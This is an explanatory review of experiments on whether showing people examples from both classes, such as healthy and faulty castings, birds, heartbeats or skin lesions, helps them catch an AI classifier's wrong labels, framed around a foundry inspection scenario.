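A reviewer who let through every flagged casting with both matches would save about 40 sound castings and ship 7 faulty ones. But few reviewers would do this arithmetic. They form an impression from the pictures, so only experiments can show whether contrasting examples improve their decisions.

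### "Why P rather than Q?"

Philosophers have a separate reason to favour contrast. Someone who asks "Why P?" often means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something else they thought might happen. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) point out that the contrast limits the explanation to the differences between the fact and the foil. An inspector who asks why the classifier flagged the bracket already knows it has a dark mark. They want to know how this mark differs from the marks on brackets the classifier passes.

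Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, add that such a question shows what the person expected, and so which gap in their knowledge the answer should fill. They also distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which describe how a small change to the case would change the outcome. This distinction is less clear when there are only two classes.

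This argument is about explaining the label, while the calculation above is about whether the label is right. The classifier might have flagged the bracket because its mark is rounder than most marks on healthy castings, and that would be a good explanation of the label even if the bracket were sound.

### Rival species on the screen

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared supporting and contrastive examples directly. Sixty people without specialist knowledge accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for bird photos, the same task as in the earlier experiment on dog breeds. Of the sixty, 33 saw the five nearest training images from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one image from each of the classifier's five most probable species.

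In one illustration, the classifier wrongly labels a bird as a Caspian tern. Five Caspian terns look convincingly like it, but so do several birds in a row of different species. The researchers drew equal numbers of right and wrong labels for the test.

| | Five images from the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
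| All judgements correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw several species rejected more than twice as many wrong labels, though they still accepted half of them. They also rejected more right labels. The signal detection measure d′ estimates how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, separately from how readily they accept labels in general. Calculated from these percentages, d′ rises from about 0.58 to 0.82, where 0 means guessing. Seeing several species therefore seems to have made people better at judging labels as well as more inclined to reject them.

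Compared with supporting examples, contrastive examples lowered people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the classifier's label was right and raised it by 27 points when the label was wrong. They therefore raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about 71% of the labels are right. The bird classifier was right on 89% of its full test set. At that rate, people would judge about 83% of the labels correctly with supporting examples and 76% with contrastive ones, the reverse of the headline result.

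The accuracy of the foundry's flags is well below the 71% line. If inspectors behaved like these participants, they would judge 59% of the flags correctly with contrastive examples and 44% with supporting ones. The classifier also passes 860 castings as healthy, and more than 99% of those labels are right. For these castings, inspectors using contrastive examples would catch about one more of the five missed faults than those using supporting examples, but they would also overrule about 96 more correct labels. A foundry that reviewed both groups might sensibly use contrastive examples only for the flags.

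These projections are based on two small groups of people judging birds. The participants also had four alternative species to consider, whereas the castings classifier has only one other class. A single row of healthy castings might prompt less doubt than four different birds, or it might make the comparison easier. The experiment had no group that saw the label alone, so it can't show whether contrastive examples are better than no examples.

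The same kind of comparison also made bird classifiers more accurate. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second program to judge whether two images show the same species. It compared each new photo with the nearest image from each of the ten most probable species, and the system used the results to adjust the classifier's scores. Accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.6% for their best classifier and from 63.0% to 74.5% for a weaker one.

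The improvement depended on training the second program on pairs from the probable species. When the researchers used pairs from randomly chosen species instead, the best system's accuracy was only 86.6%. Random pairs were usually too easy to tell apart to teach the program the subtle differences.

### Alternatives without pictures

A screen can also name an alternative without showing examples of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a version of this by giving people an AI model's two most likely answers. The model was right on 46 (38%) of 122 questions where it had low confidence, close to the foundry's 32%.

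*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people the two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the baseline when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Seeing a second answer apparently did little to help people catch errors. The bird pictures may have worked better because they gave people something to check, although the two experiments used different tasks and baselines.

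Arguments for and against an answer may also give people something to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using a language model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The experiment used written arguments, so it is only indirect evidence about training examples. The participants had finished secondary school but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

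| | Answer only | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| False trust | 47.3% | 43.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When people saw arguments for and against an answer, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. The one-sided argument made them accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, much as supporting examples did for dog breeds.

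The differences are small for an experiment of this size. The 25 people in each condition together judged about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over showing the answer alone amounts to about seven judgements, which chance could easily produce. Overall accuracy was 60.4% whether people saw both arguments or the model's raw reasoning, although those who saw the reasoning accepted more wrong answers (54.0%).

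### Likeness that people can see

Contrastive examples help only if people can see the similarity that the software measures. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested this with images of butterflies and moths, and with chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia. Participants saw a new image beside one training image from each class and chose the class without seeing the classifier's answer. The researchers call this setup neutral decision support.

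To match the embedding to human judgement, the researchers first showed crowdworkers a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like it. They collected 4,000 such answers for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They then trained the model to minimise

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)}-\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;(1-\lambda)\sum_{(r,a,b)}\max\bigl(d(r,a)-d(r,b)+1,\;0\bigr)$$

The left-hand sum penalises the model for giving a low probability to an image's correct class. In the right-hand sum, $r$ is the reference image, $a$ is the image people judged more similar to it, $b$ is the other image, and $d$ is distance in the embedding. This second penalty is zero when $a$ is at least 1 closer to $r$ than $b$ is. For example, if $a$ is 2 away and $b$ is 2.5 away, the penalty is 0.5. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gave the two sums equal weight.

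| Examples shown, one from each class | Insects classified correctly | X-rays classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, embedding matched to people | 95.3% | 79.1% |

Choosing examples with the ordinary embedding was worse than choosing them at random for the insects and no better for the X-rays, even though the ordinary classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both tasks. A foundry could therefore have a very accurate classifier and still get misleading examples from it.

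The problem was probably mostly with the examples from the other class. When Liu and colleagues compared insects retrieved from the same class, people preferred the human-matched embedding's choice only 53% of the time, so both embeddings found similar-looking examples within a class. Their simulations also suggested that the ordinary embedding matched human judgments of similarity poorly across classes. A classifier can learn to separate moths from butterflies without learning which moth looks most like a given butterfly.

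Inspectors could supply the same kind of judgements for castings. The choice of judges would matter, because an embedding trained on novices' judgements might place a pore and a thin section close together when an experienced inspector would see them as different. Liu and colleagues also warn against choosing examples from an embedding built only to imitate human judgement while a different model makes the prediction. Such examples would look convincing without reflecting how the classifier works, which they call persuasion instead of justification.

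The neutral design would be hard to copy at the foundry. If only flagged castings reach the reviewer, the reviewer can tell that the classifier called each one anomalous, even if the word "anomalous" is hidden. The foundry would have to mix in castings that the classifier had passed, which would give the reviewer more images to check.

### Contrast that still persuades

A screen can show examples from both classes and still push people towards the classifier's answer. Liu and colleagues showed this by pairing the nearest example from the predicted class with the farthest example from the other class. With the embedding matched to people, accuracy was 97.8% on the insects and 90.0% on the X-rays, higher than with the nearest example from each class.

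The accuracy rose because the classifier was nearly always right. To reach 90% on the X-rays, people must have agreed with its hidden answer about 92% of the time, assuming they did so equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. Inspectors who agreed with the foundry's flags that often would judge only about 35% of them correctly. For a falsely flagged bracket, they would see the faulty casting most like it and the sound casting least like it. Liu and colleagues used this design to test their embeddings and advise against using it in practice because it would probably lead to over-reliance.

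Bayesian teaching can produce a similar imbalance when it leaves out the closest healthy case. The simplest safeguard is to choose examples from both classes by the same rule, such as showing the three nearest castings from each.

van der Waa and colleagues found that contrast could persuade people even when the researchers had meant both examples to be as similar as possible to the current case. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. A simulated system gave advice based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. The example-based explanations described one past situation in which the same advice had proved correct and another in which the alternative had.

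In the experiment on decisions, 45 people practised with feedback on 18 situations and then judged 30 more. The system's advice was right two-thirds of the time. People who saw contrastive examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001). So did people who saw contrastive rules, which stated the threshold at which the advice would change (p = 0.049).

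Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions. People averaged the most correct decisions with examples, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Most of the advice was right, so people could become slightly more accurate by following it more often, without learning when to doubt it.

The examples may explain some of the persuasion. In the researchers' illustration, the temperature is 8 °C and the system advises a lower dose. The supporting case is from the day before, when it was 7 °C, and the contrasting case is from two months earlier, when it was 31 °C. The current situation looks far more like the supporting case, so the comparison makes the advice seem obvious.

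The system had also given correct advice in both past situations, so a person saw no failures, whichever class the examples came from. On average, participants estimated the system's accuracy at 75%, when it was 67%, although they overestimated it both with and without explanations.

At the foundry, examples of sound castings could create the same impression if they included only castings that the classifier had correctly passed. Including sound castings that it had wrongly flagged, with both the true label and the classifier's label, would avoid this. In the experiment with income data and biographies, such errors were a useful warning.

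### Feeling informed and losing trust

People may like contrastive examples without learning much from them. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) asked members of the public to imagine buying a house with help from an AI system that rated each house as high or low in value. The example-based explanation listed the five most similar houses from each class. Other versions showed the importance of each feature, such as living area, or combined this with the examples. The researchers recruited 114 people and analysed the answers of the 86 who passed attention checks.

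| | No explanation | Feature importance | Examples from both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the prediction was made" (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| Confidence in own decision (out of 5) | 3.52 | 3.68 | 3.98 |
| Score for predicting the system's answers | 8.40 | 7.20 | 8.83 |

Examples significantly improved the ratings, but the difference between 8.83 and 8.40 was not significant. People felt more confident but did not get measurably better at predicting the system. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too simple to show an improvement, which is plausible because people did well even with no explanation. Some participants also found the tables of houses hard to read.

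LEAFAGE sorts the training houses by the value the model predicts, not their true value. This suits its purpose, which is to show where the model separates the classes. In the foundry, however, this sorting would place a sound casting among the "anomalous" examples if the classifier had wrongly flagged it. A reviewer who thought the labels came from an inspector would then see extra support for a false flag. A contrastive screen therefore needs to show whether its labels come from the classifier or an inspector.

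Examples from other classes can also lower people's opinion of a classifier. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested this with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online platform where people draw an object and a program tries to guess it. "Normative" explanations showed other drawings from the same class, such as avocados for someone who drew an avocado. "Comparative" explanations showed similar drawings from other classes, such as pears or potatoes.

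When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Comparative examples did not reliably have this effect. Cai and colleagues suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the program's limitations and may have surprised people. If a drawing looks nothing like a potato, seeing the potatoes that the program matched to it makes the mistake look worse. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, neither kind of example had an effect when the program guessed correctly.

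These results concern understanding and trust, since the users already knew what they had drawn and had no decision to make. Unlike supporting examples, the normative examples shown after a failure came from the correct class instead of the class that the program had guessed, so they could not have misled anyone about the right answer.

Lower trust is a drawback if the aim is to make people like the program. It could help the foundry's reviewer, who should have some distrust of a classifier whose flags are wrong two times in three. But the reviewer may also reject correct flags, a problem that appeared in the bird experiment. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues warn that several alternatives could reduce people's confidence enough to harm urgent, high-stakes decisions.

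### Choosing the alternative

Even a good explanation of why a classifier chose P rather than Q can be useless to someone who never considered Q. Software usually uses the class closest to the predicted one as Q, the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues argue that this reflects how the model represents the task, and that a better foil is the answer a person would probably have given. They tested the idea on 628 people who chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional characters.

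The researchers first collected unaided answers from other people and trained a simple model to predict them. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. According to the explanation, many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI suggests pilates. The explanation then covers only where the two differ: resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided version lists all the reasons for pilates, including that it is low-intensity and can be done indoors.

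Participants completed five tasks alone, 14 with or without help, and another five alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for how they did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% |
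| Contrast with the answer people were likely to give | 47% |

Using the predicted answer as the foil worked significantly better than giving a one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant, so the evidence that a foil has to match what people are thinking is weaker than the averages suggest. People's own answers worked no better as foils than the predicted ones, although they should be the best foils. Decisions made with help were no less accurate with contrastive explanations than with one-sided ones.

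This experiment used written explanations and measured what people learned. A reviewer might learn to recognise pores from such explanations and still accept a false flag while the label is on the screen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues also designed the AI's errors so that neither the suggestion nor the foil was correct. With seven possible answers, a contrast between two can leave out the right one and direct attention to the difference between two wrong ones. The bird classifier made this less likely by including five candidate species.

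With two classes, the correct answer is always on the screen, but the choice of healthy examples still matters. Suppose an inspector wonders whether the bracket's mark is just a scratch. The nearest healthy casting might have a thin section instead, which would leave the inspector's question unanswered. The foundry could keep a record of sound castings that inspectors had mistaken for faulty ones and choose healthy examples from those. This would follow the same principle as predicting people's likely answers, though none of these experiments tested it with images.

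Even when the alternative outcome is fixed, an explanation can compare a case with several things. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to rank six explanations for an automated decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Three contrasted the refusal with an approval. One described another customer who had received a loan, one described the same applicant's successful application two years earlier, and one gave the income that would have led to approval. The others listed all the causes or described similar customers whom the bank had also refused.

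Ahn and colleagues found that people did not generally like the contrastive explanations best or find them the easiest to understand. Preferences varied with the person and the situation, and the situations also included a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation and a delayed journey. Participants gave opinions on written scenarios in which they imagined receiving a decision, not checking one. The results are a reason to doubt that everyone finds contrast natural, but they don't show how well contrast helps people detect errors.

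The foundry has a similar choice for the healthy side of the screen, which could show a different bracket from the training data, an earlier bracket from the same mould, or an altered image of the flagged bracket with the mark removed. The altered image would be the closest match, differing only in the mark. *Comparables XAI* (2026) reports that people were willing to consider close hypothetical cases in place of more distant real ones, but trusted them somewhat less. That caution would be justified here, because removing the mark shows what the classifier reacted to, but a real bracket with a similar mark and a confirmed healthy label shows that such a mark can be harmless.

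## Healthy and anomalous examples in medicine and industry

The ideal experiment for the foundry would show people real healthy and anomalous training cases beside a classifier's label, and measure accuracy, trust and false priming together. None of the experiments found so far measures all three. Liu and colleagues showed people a normal chest X-ray next to one with pneumonia, but they hid the classifier's answer, so a wrong label could not prime anyone. The closest experiment that did show the classifier's answer used recordings of heartbeats.

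### Heartbeats and their neighbours

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line with a spike for each beat. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface for checking a classifier that labels single beats as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. Normal beats made up 89.3% of the data. The classifier was right 98.3% of the time overall, but only about 70% on the two rarest classes, supraventricular ectopic beats (2.7% of the data) and fusion beats (0.8%).

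For each new heartbeat, the software finds the 50 nearest training beats in the network's last hidden layer. It doesn't filter them by class, so healthy and anomalous examples appear together whenever both are close to the new beat. A bar chart shows how many neighbours belong to each class, and the most common class is the prediction. In one example, 30 neighbours were supraventricular and 20 were normal. The neighbours are also shown as a row of dots ordered by similarity, and the user can select any stretch of the row to see those recordings overlaid.

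Eleven physicians and three medical students tried this screen and a comparison screen, in random order. The comparison screen showed the predicted class, its probability and highlights on the parts of the beat that most influenced the prediction. In a final round, participants saw the neighbours again and could also use an editor to stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and see how the prediction changed. Each round had 12 beats, and the prediction was wrong for four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the predictions.

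| Prediction | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

People agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones when shown highlights, but less often when shown neighbours. Agreement with wrong predictions fell from 73% to 48%, a difference of about 14 of the 56 judgements that the group made on them. Participants varied a lot, with standard deviations of 23 and 27 percentage points, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

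A reviewer can also disagree with a wrong prediction without knowing the right answer. Participants often wanted more information about the signal or the patient before deciding. A foundry could allow for this by letting the reviewer order a second X-ray from another angle. If the screen offered only "accept" and "overrule", a reviewer with the same doubt could choose either.

Participants thought aloud, so the researchers could hear false priming as it happened. One physician started to call an abnormal beat abnormal, saw that the classifier had labelled it "normal", and then found reasons to agree, such as the small size of the main spike. Seven of the 14 participants talked themselves out of a correct first impression in this way while using the highlights. The paper gives no matching count for the neighbours, and nobody recorded a formal first judgement, so these reversals cannot be used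 to calculate a rate.

People could use the neighbours to question the classifier's label. In one case the classifier labelled a new beat "normal", but a participant noticed that it lacked a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, which the normal neighbours had. The supraventricular neighbours also lacked the bump, so the participant correctly overruled the label. A participant who saw only normal beats could not have compared the new beat with the supraventricular ones.

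The experiment does not establish that showing examples from two classes is better than showing examples from one, because everyone who saw neighbours saw all the classes that the search returned. No group saw only supporting examples, and no group saw only the label. The bar chart may also explain some of the benefit, since an even split between classes is an obvious warning, while many participants did not know how to interpret a probability. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and did not use a trust questionnaire. Still, all the participants said they gave a prediction less weight when the overlaid recordings varied a lot.

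The examples worked worst for the rare classes. The training data had too few similar supraventricular beats to fill the list, so some of the neighbours looked wrong, and participants did not realise that a shortage of data was the reason. Some labels were also puzzling. Two beats that look almost identical on their own can have different labels because the people who labelled the data had seen the beats before and after each one.

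### Why healthy examples are more dependable

Most of these difficulties affect the anomalous side of the screen more than the healthy side. Anomalous examples are rare, which makes close matches harder to find and the anomalous labels less reliable. Suppose the person who labelled the foundry's 950 sound and 50 faulty training castings got 2% of each class wrong. One faulty casting would be labelled "healthy", and 19 sound ones would be labelled "anomalous". About 0.1% of the 932 castings labelled healthy would therefore be mislabelled, compared with 28% of the 68 labelled anomalous.

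Anomalies can also be of kinds absent from the training data. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) tested this with coloured digits. They defined "normal" as any digit that was red or a one, so a blue zero or a yellow eight was an anomaly. They trained one classifier on only normal digits and blue anomalies, then tested it on anomalies of every colour. It gave a random anomaly a higher anomaly score than a random normal digit 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on normal digits and a large collection of unrelated images, without any of these anomalies, reached 98%.

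A reviewer who relies on anomalous examples could have the same blind spot. Castings sometimes have cold shuts, seams where two streams of metal met without fusing. If the training data contain pores and cracks but no cold shuts, even the nearest anomalous example to a cold shut will be a poor match, which may count against a correct flag. A healthy example does not depend on anyone having seen the fault before, because a cold shut looks unlike a sound casting too. With both kinds of example in view, the reviewer can tell four situations apart:

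| | Resembles known faults | Does not resemble known faults |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles healthy castings | Ambiguous | Probably sound |
| Does not resemble healthy castings | Probably faulty | A new kind of fault, or an unusual sound part |

The examples that support a flag show only which column the casting belongs in. If it belongs in the right-hand column, they can't show whether it is probably sound or has a new kind of fault.

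Healthy examples also have a weakness, because healthy cases can vary. Circuit boards of one design should all look the same, so a single good board is an excellent reference. Healthy chests, hearts and skin differ from person to person, so a doctor may need several healthy examples to learn which differences are harmless. Brackets with thin edges vary more than circuit boards but less than healthy body parts.

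### Unusual but harmless

Industry often faces the problem in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. A planned shutdown looks as unusual in a machine's data as a breakdown, but engineers only want to be alerted to the breakdown. In *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection*, Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) tested whether a healthy reference helps people tell such cases apart. Factory data would have been too hard for members of the public, so the researchers used records of New York taxi rides and asked people whether each unusual period was due to extreme weather or to something else, such as a public holiday.

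The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds them. It learns the patterns of ordinary days, so it rebuilds unusual ones badly, and the system flags a period when the error is larger than 99% of the errors in the training data. The explanation was a counterfactual, a version of the same period changed just enough for the detector to classify it as normal. On average, about three of the six measurements were changed, such as the number of trips or the share of the fare that went to tips. The screen showed these "expected values" beside the real ones.

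The researchers recruited 66 people online and analysed 43 of them. Each judged eight events, four of which were extreme weather.

| | Without expected values | With expected values |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 21 |
| Correct answers | 55% | 70% |
| Average time per event | 31 seconds | 26 seconds |

Showing people the expected values significantly improved their accuracy (p = 0.021) but did not significantly change how long they took. People without the expected values did little better than chance, even though the previous three weeks of taxi data, with the unusual period marked, gave them a general healthy reference. Because the expected values showed a normal version of the same hours, the result suggests that a healthy example helps most when it closely matches the case.

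The result is fairly fragile. The researchers excluded seventeen people who failed the comprehension questions, four who answered too quickly, and two outliers, both from the group with expected values. In an experiment this small, a few exclusions can change a p-value considerably. The experiment also could not test for false priming. All eight events were real anomalies and the detector did not classify the weather, so there was no wrong label to follow.

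### Generated skin lesions

Dermatologists have a harder version of the foundry's task, because a melanoma can look much like an ordinary mole. In *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (2024), Metta, Beretta and colleagues tested examples from both sides of such distinctions in a survey of 156 people, 27% of whom had a background in medicine or dermatology. They had already reported the same survey in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

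The examples were artificial images made by a program called ABELE, not photographs of patients. ABELE represents the new lesion as 256 numbers, varies them to produce similar lesions, and has the classifier label each one. It then shows some "exemplars", which the classifier puts in the same class as the new lesion, and "counter-exemplars", which the classifier puts in a different class. No doctor has diagnosed these images, so if the classifier has learned to recognize melanoma incorrectly, both sets will reflect the error.

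Each of the ten questions had four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
2. They saw a lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100.
3. They saw the same lesion and label with examples, and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the examples had helped.

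In the first part, people with a medical background chose correctly 91% of the time and the others 79%. Nobody did the task without examples, so these scores do not show that the examples helped.

Average confidence in the classifier rose from 67.7 to 77.1 after people saw the examples. In the sixth question, the label was wrong but the examples supported it. Confidence in that label started the lowest, at 53.1, and rose the most, by about 22%. Metta and colleagues suggest that participants initially resisted the bad advice and gave in when the examples supported it.

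This looks a lot like false priming, although the survey measured confidence and did not ask people to accept or reject the label. The result also comes from a single question, and the label with the lowest starting score had the most room to rise. Still, confidence rose even with counter-exemplars on the screen. Participants said the exemplars influenced them more than the counter-exemplars did. That may be because the classifier chose among eight diagnoses, so a counter-exemplar shows one alternative to the predicted diagnosis and gives little information about the other six.

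Medical participants were warier. Their confidence averaged 78 on the first five questions, 56 on the sixth, which had the wrong label, and 64 on the last four. Nobody had told them that the sixth label was wrong, so they seem to have noticed the error themselves, much as experience gave radiologists some protection in the mammography experiment. Their loss of confidence carried over to the last four questions, although those labels were all correct. A foundry reviewer who spots one incorrect flag could likewise become too ready to reject the next correct one.

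In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues compared several ways of presenting an AI system's output to clinicians. Showing the probability of each diagnosis improved their accuracy more than showing similar real images from a database. Faulty AI output also misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. Probabilities are quicker to use because clinicians don't have to work out what a set of images implies, but this perhaps also makes clinicians more likely to follow the probabilities when they are wrong.

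### What the 2026 clinical review found

A recent review is much more favourable to examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that analyse medical images. Thirty-seven used heat maps or other scores for parts of the image, and 11 used example-based methods. The reviewers conclude that example-based methods gave the most consistently positive results.

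The strongest evidence for such examples is an experiment with counterfactual X-rays. A generative program changed each X-ray just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, so that a viewer could compare a diseased lung with a healthy-looking version of it. The researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see either these images or one of two kinds of heat map. People who saw the counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction with the explanations.

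The experiment was well designed, with a sample size planned in advance, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. The review was meant to include only studies with healthcare professionals, yet its total of 861 clinicians seems to include these participants.

The second study is more directly relevant to false priming. Ten clinicians used a protocol its designers called "judicial", which presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, as in a trial. They diagnosed more accurately than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. Such evidence does not have to consist of training examples, though, so the benefit might come from seeing opposing evidence of any kind.

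With only ten people, a split at least as uneven as eight improving and two getting worse would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues account for small groups by rating any study with 10 to 19 clinicians as having at least a "moderate" risk of bias. This includes the other study they rely on, in which 16 clinicians saw similar cases before any diagnosis. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias.

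In a further study, six clinicians used a system that compares parts of an image with prototypes it has learned. The explanations made them more confident in the system's predictions, whether those were right or wrong. The review classifies such prototype methods as example-based, but it discusses this finding in its section on heat maps and counts it against heat maps. Including the study with the other example-based studies would make their record less consistent.

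The category is also broad. Half of the example-based methods that the review lists are counterfactuals, most of which alter or generate images. Results for counterfactuals are weak evidence about screens that show real training cases. The reviewers did not combine the results statistically, because the studies differed too much in their tasks, participants and measures. The favourable rating is a good reason to run larger trials of examples, but a hospital or foundry would be unwise to choose a screen because of it.

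The review's figures combine all types of explanation. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six tested directly whether explanations reduce the risk of accepting a wrong prediction, and only two of those, the judicial protocol and the study of similar cases, found a benefit. In another of the six, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time on cases where it had deliberately been made to give a wrong answer. Developers therefore know much more about raising clinicians' trust in a classifier than about helping them catch its errors.

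### Heat maps in a factory and a clinic

Heat maps make a useful comparison because researchers have tested them on real inspectors. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with workers at a Siemens electronics factory and one with 113 American radiologists. Each worker (48 in all, inferred from the total of 9,600 assessments) checked 200 product images for faults such as missing components. Each radiologist checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and half also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the score.

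| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heat map | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty or diseased cases that people identified and the share of sound or healthy ones. It rose in both experiments. The factory workers became better at both following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. The radiologists followed more of both the correct and the wrong predictions, which raised their balanced accuracy because most of the predictions were correct.

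Heat maps raised the radiologists' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 6.9 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they help overall only if at least 42% of predictions are right. Only 32% of the foundry's flags are right. If its inspectors behaved like the radiologists, heat maps would reduce the share of flags they judge correctly from 62% to 61%. If they behaved like the factory workers, the share would rise from 89% to 97%.

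Both groups of factory workers saw a reference image of a faultless product, which is normal practice at Siemens. A worker with a heat map could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the good product and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had heat maps but no reference image, and no single healthy chest could have served as one.

This is only a plausible explanation, because no group in the factory worked without the reference. A missing component may also be easier to see than a lung lesion. But the factory result differs from the results of most other tests of heat maps. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's prediction, and adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

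The foundry could settle the matter with an inexpensive test, showing some inspectors the heat map alone, some a healthy bracket from the same mould alone, and some both. If the healthy bracket explains the Siemens result, inspectors who see both should reject far more false flags than those who see only the heat map.

### Tools that nobody has tested on reviewers

*Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid, 2024) presents NearCAIPI, an inspection system that finds matched healthy and anomalous examples, and applies it to photographs of castings and weld seams. The system uses "near hits", the most similar images from the same class, and "near misses", the most similar images from the other class. For a weld with an irregular surface, the near hit is another faulty weld and the near miss is the most similar sound weld.

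NearCAIPI is meant to improve the classifier, with a person's help:

1. The software picks an image about which the classifier is unsure.
2. The classifier labels the image, and a heat map shows the region behind the label.
3. The person corrects the label or the region if either is wrong.
4. If the label was wrong, the software also shows a near hit and a near miss, and the person checks those as well.
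5. The software adds the corrected images to the training data, along with altered copies that zoom in or out on the fault, and retrains the classifier.

The near hit and near miss therefore appear only after the person has noticed the error, so they can't help anyone notice it. To use them against false priming, a foundry would have to show them earlier, while the person is deciding.

Gramelt and colleagues simulated the person with a program that always gave the correct answer. On the castings, the classifier reached 93% accuracy after ten rounds, compared with 92% for the same method without near hits and misses and 82% when the software added random images. On the welds, it reached 88% after seven rounds, compared with 83% without near hits and misses. The welding scores move in steps of about 2.5 points, as they would with 40 test images, so that gap may represent only two welds. Gramelt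 and colleagues say that the approach makes the system more trustworthy, but these tests involved no human users.

The same paper shows that a heat map can miss the fault even when the classifier's label is correct. One classifier labelled every test casting correctly, but the hottest point on its heat map was inside the expert-marked fault only 51% of the time. For welds the figure was 20%. A reviewer who compared that point with the same place on a healthy part would often be comparing two pieces of sound metal.

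Fraunhofer IIS's *Explainable AI Demonstrator* also shows near hits and near misses for industrial components, together with prototypes, heat maps and explanations in words. It presents the methods to companies and reports no user test.

Liznerski and colleagues go a step further and generate the healthy example. For an anomalous image $x$ and a detector $\phi$ whose score runs from 0 (normal) to 1, they look for an altered image $\bar{x}$ that meets two conditions:

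$$\phi(\bar{x})\approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert \bar{x}-x\rVert_1\le\epsilon$$

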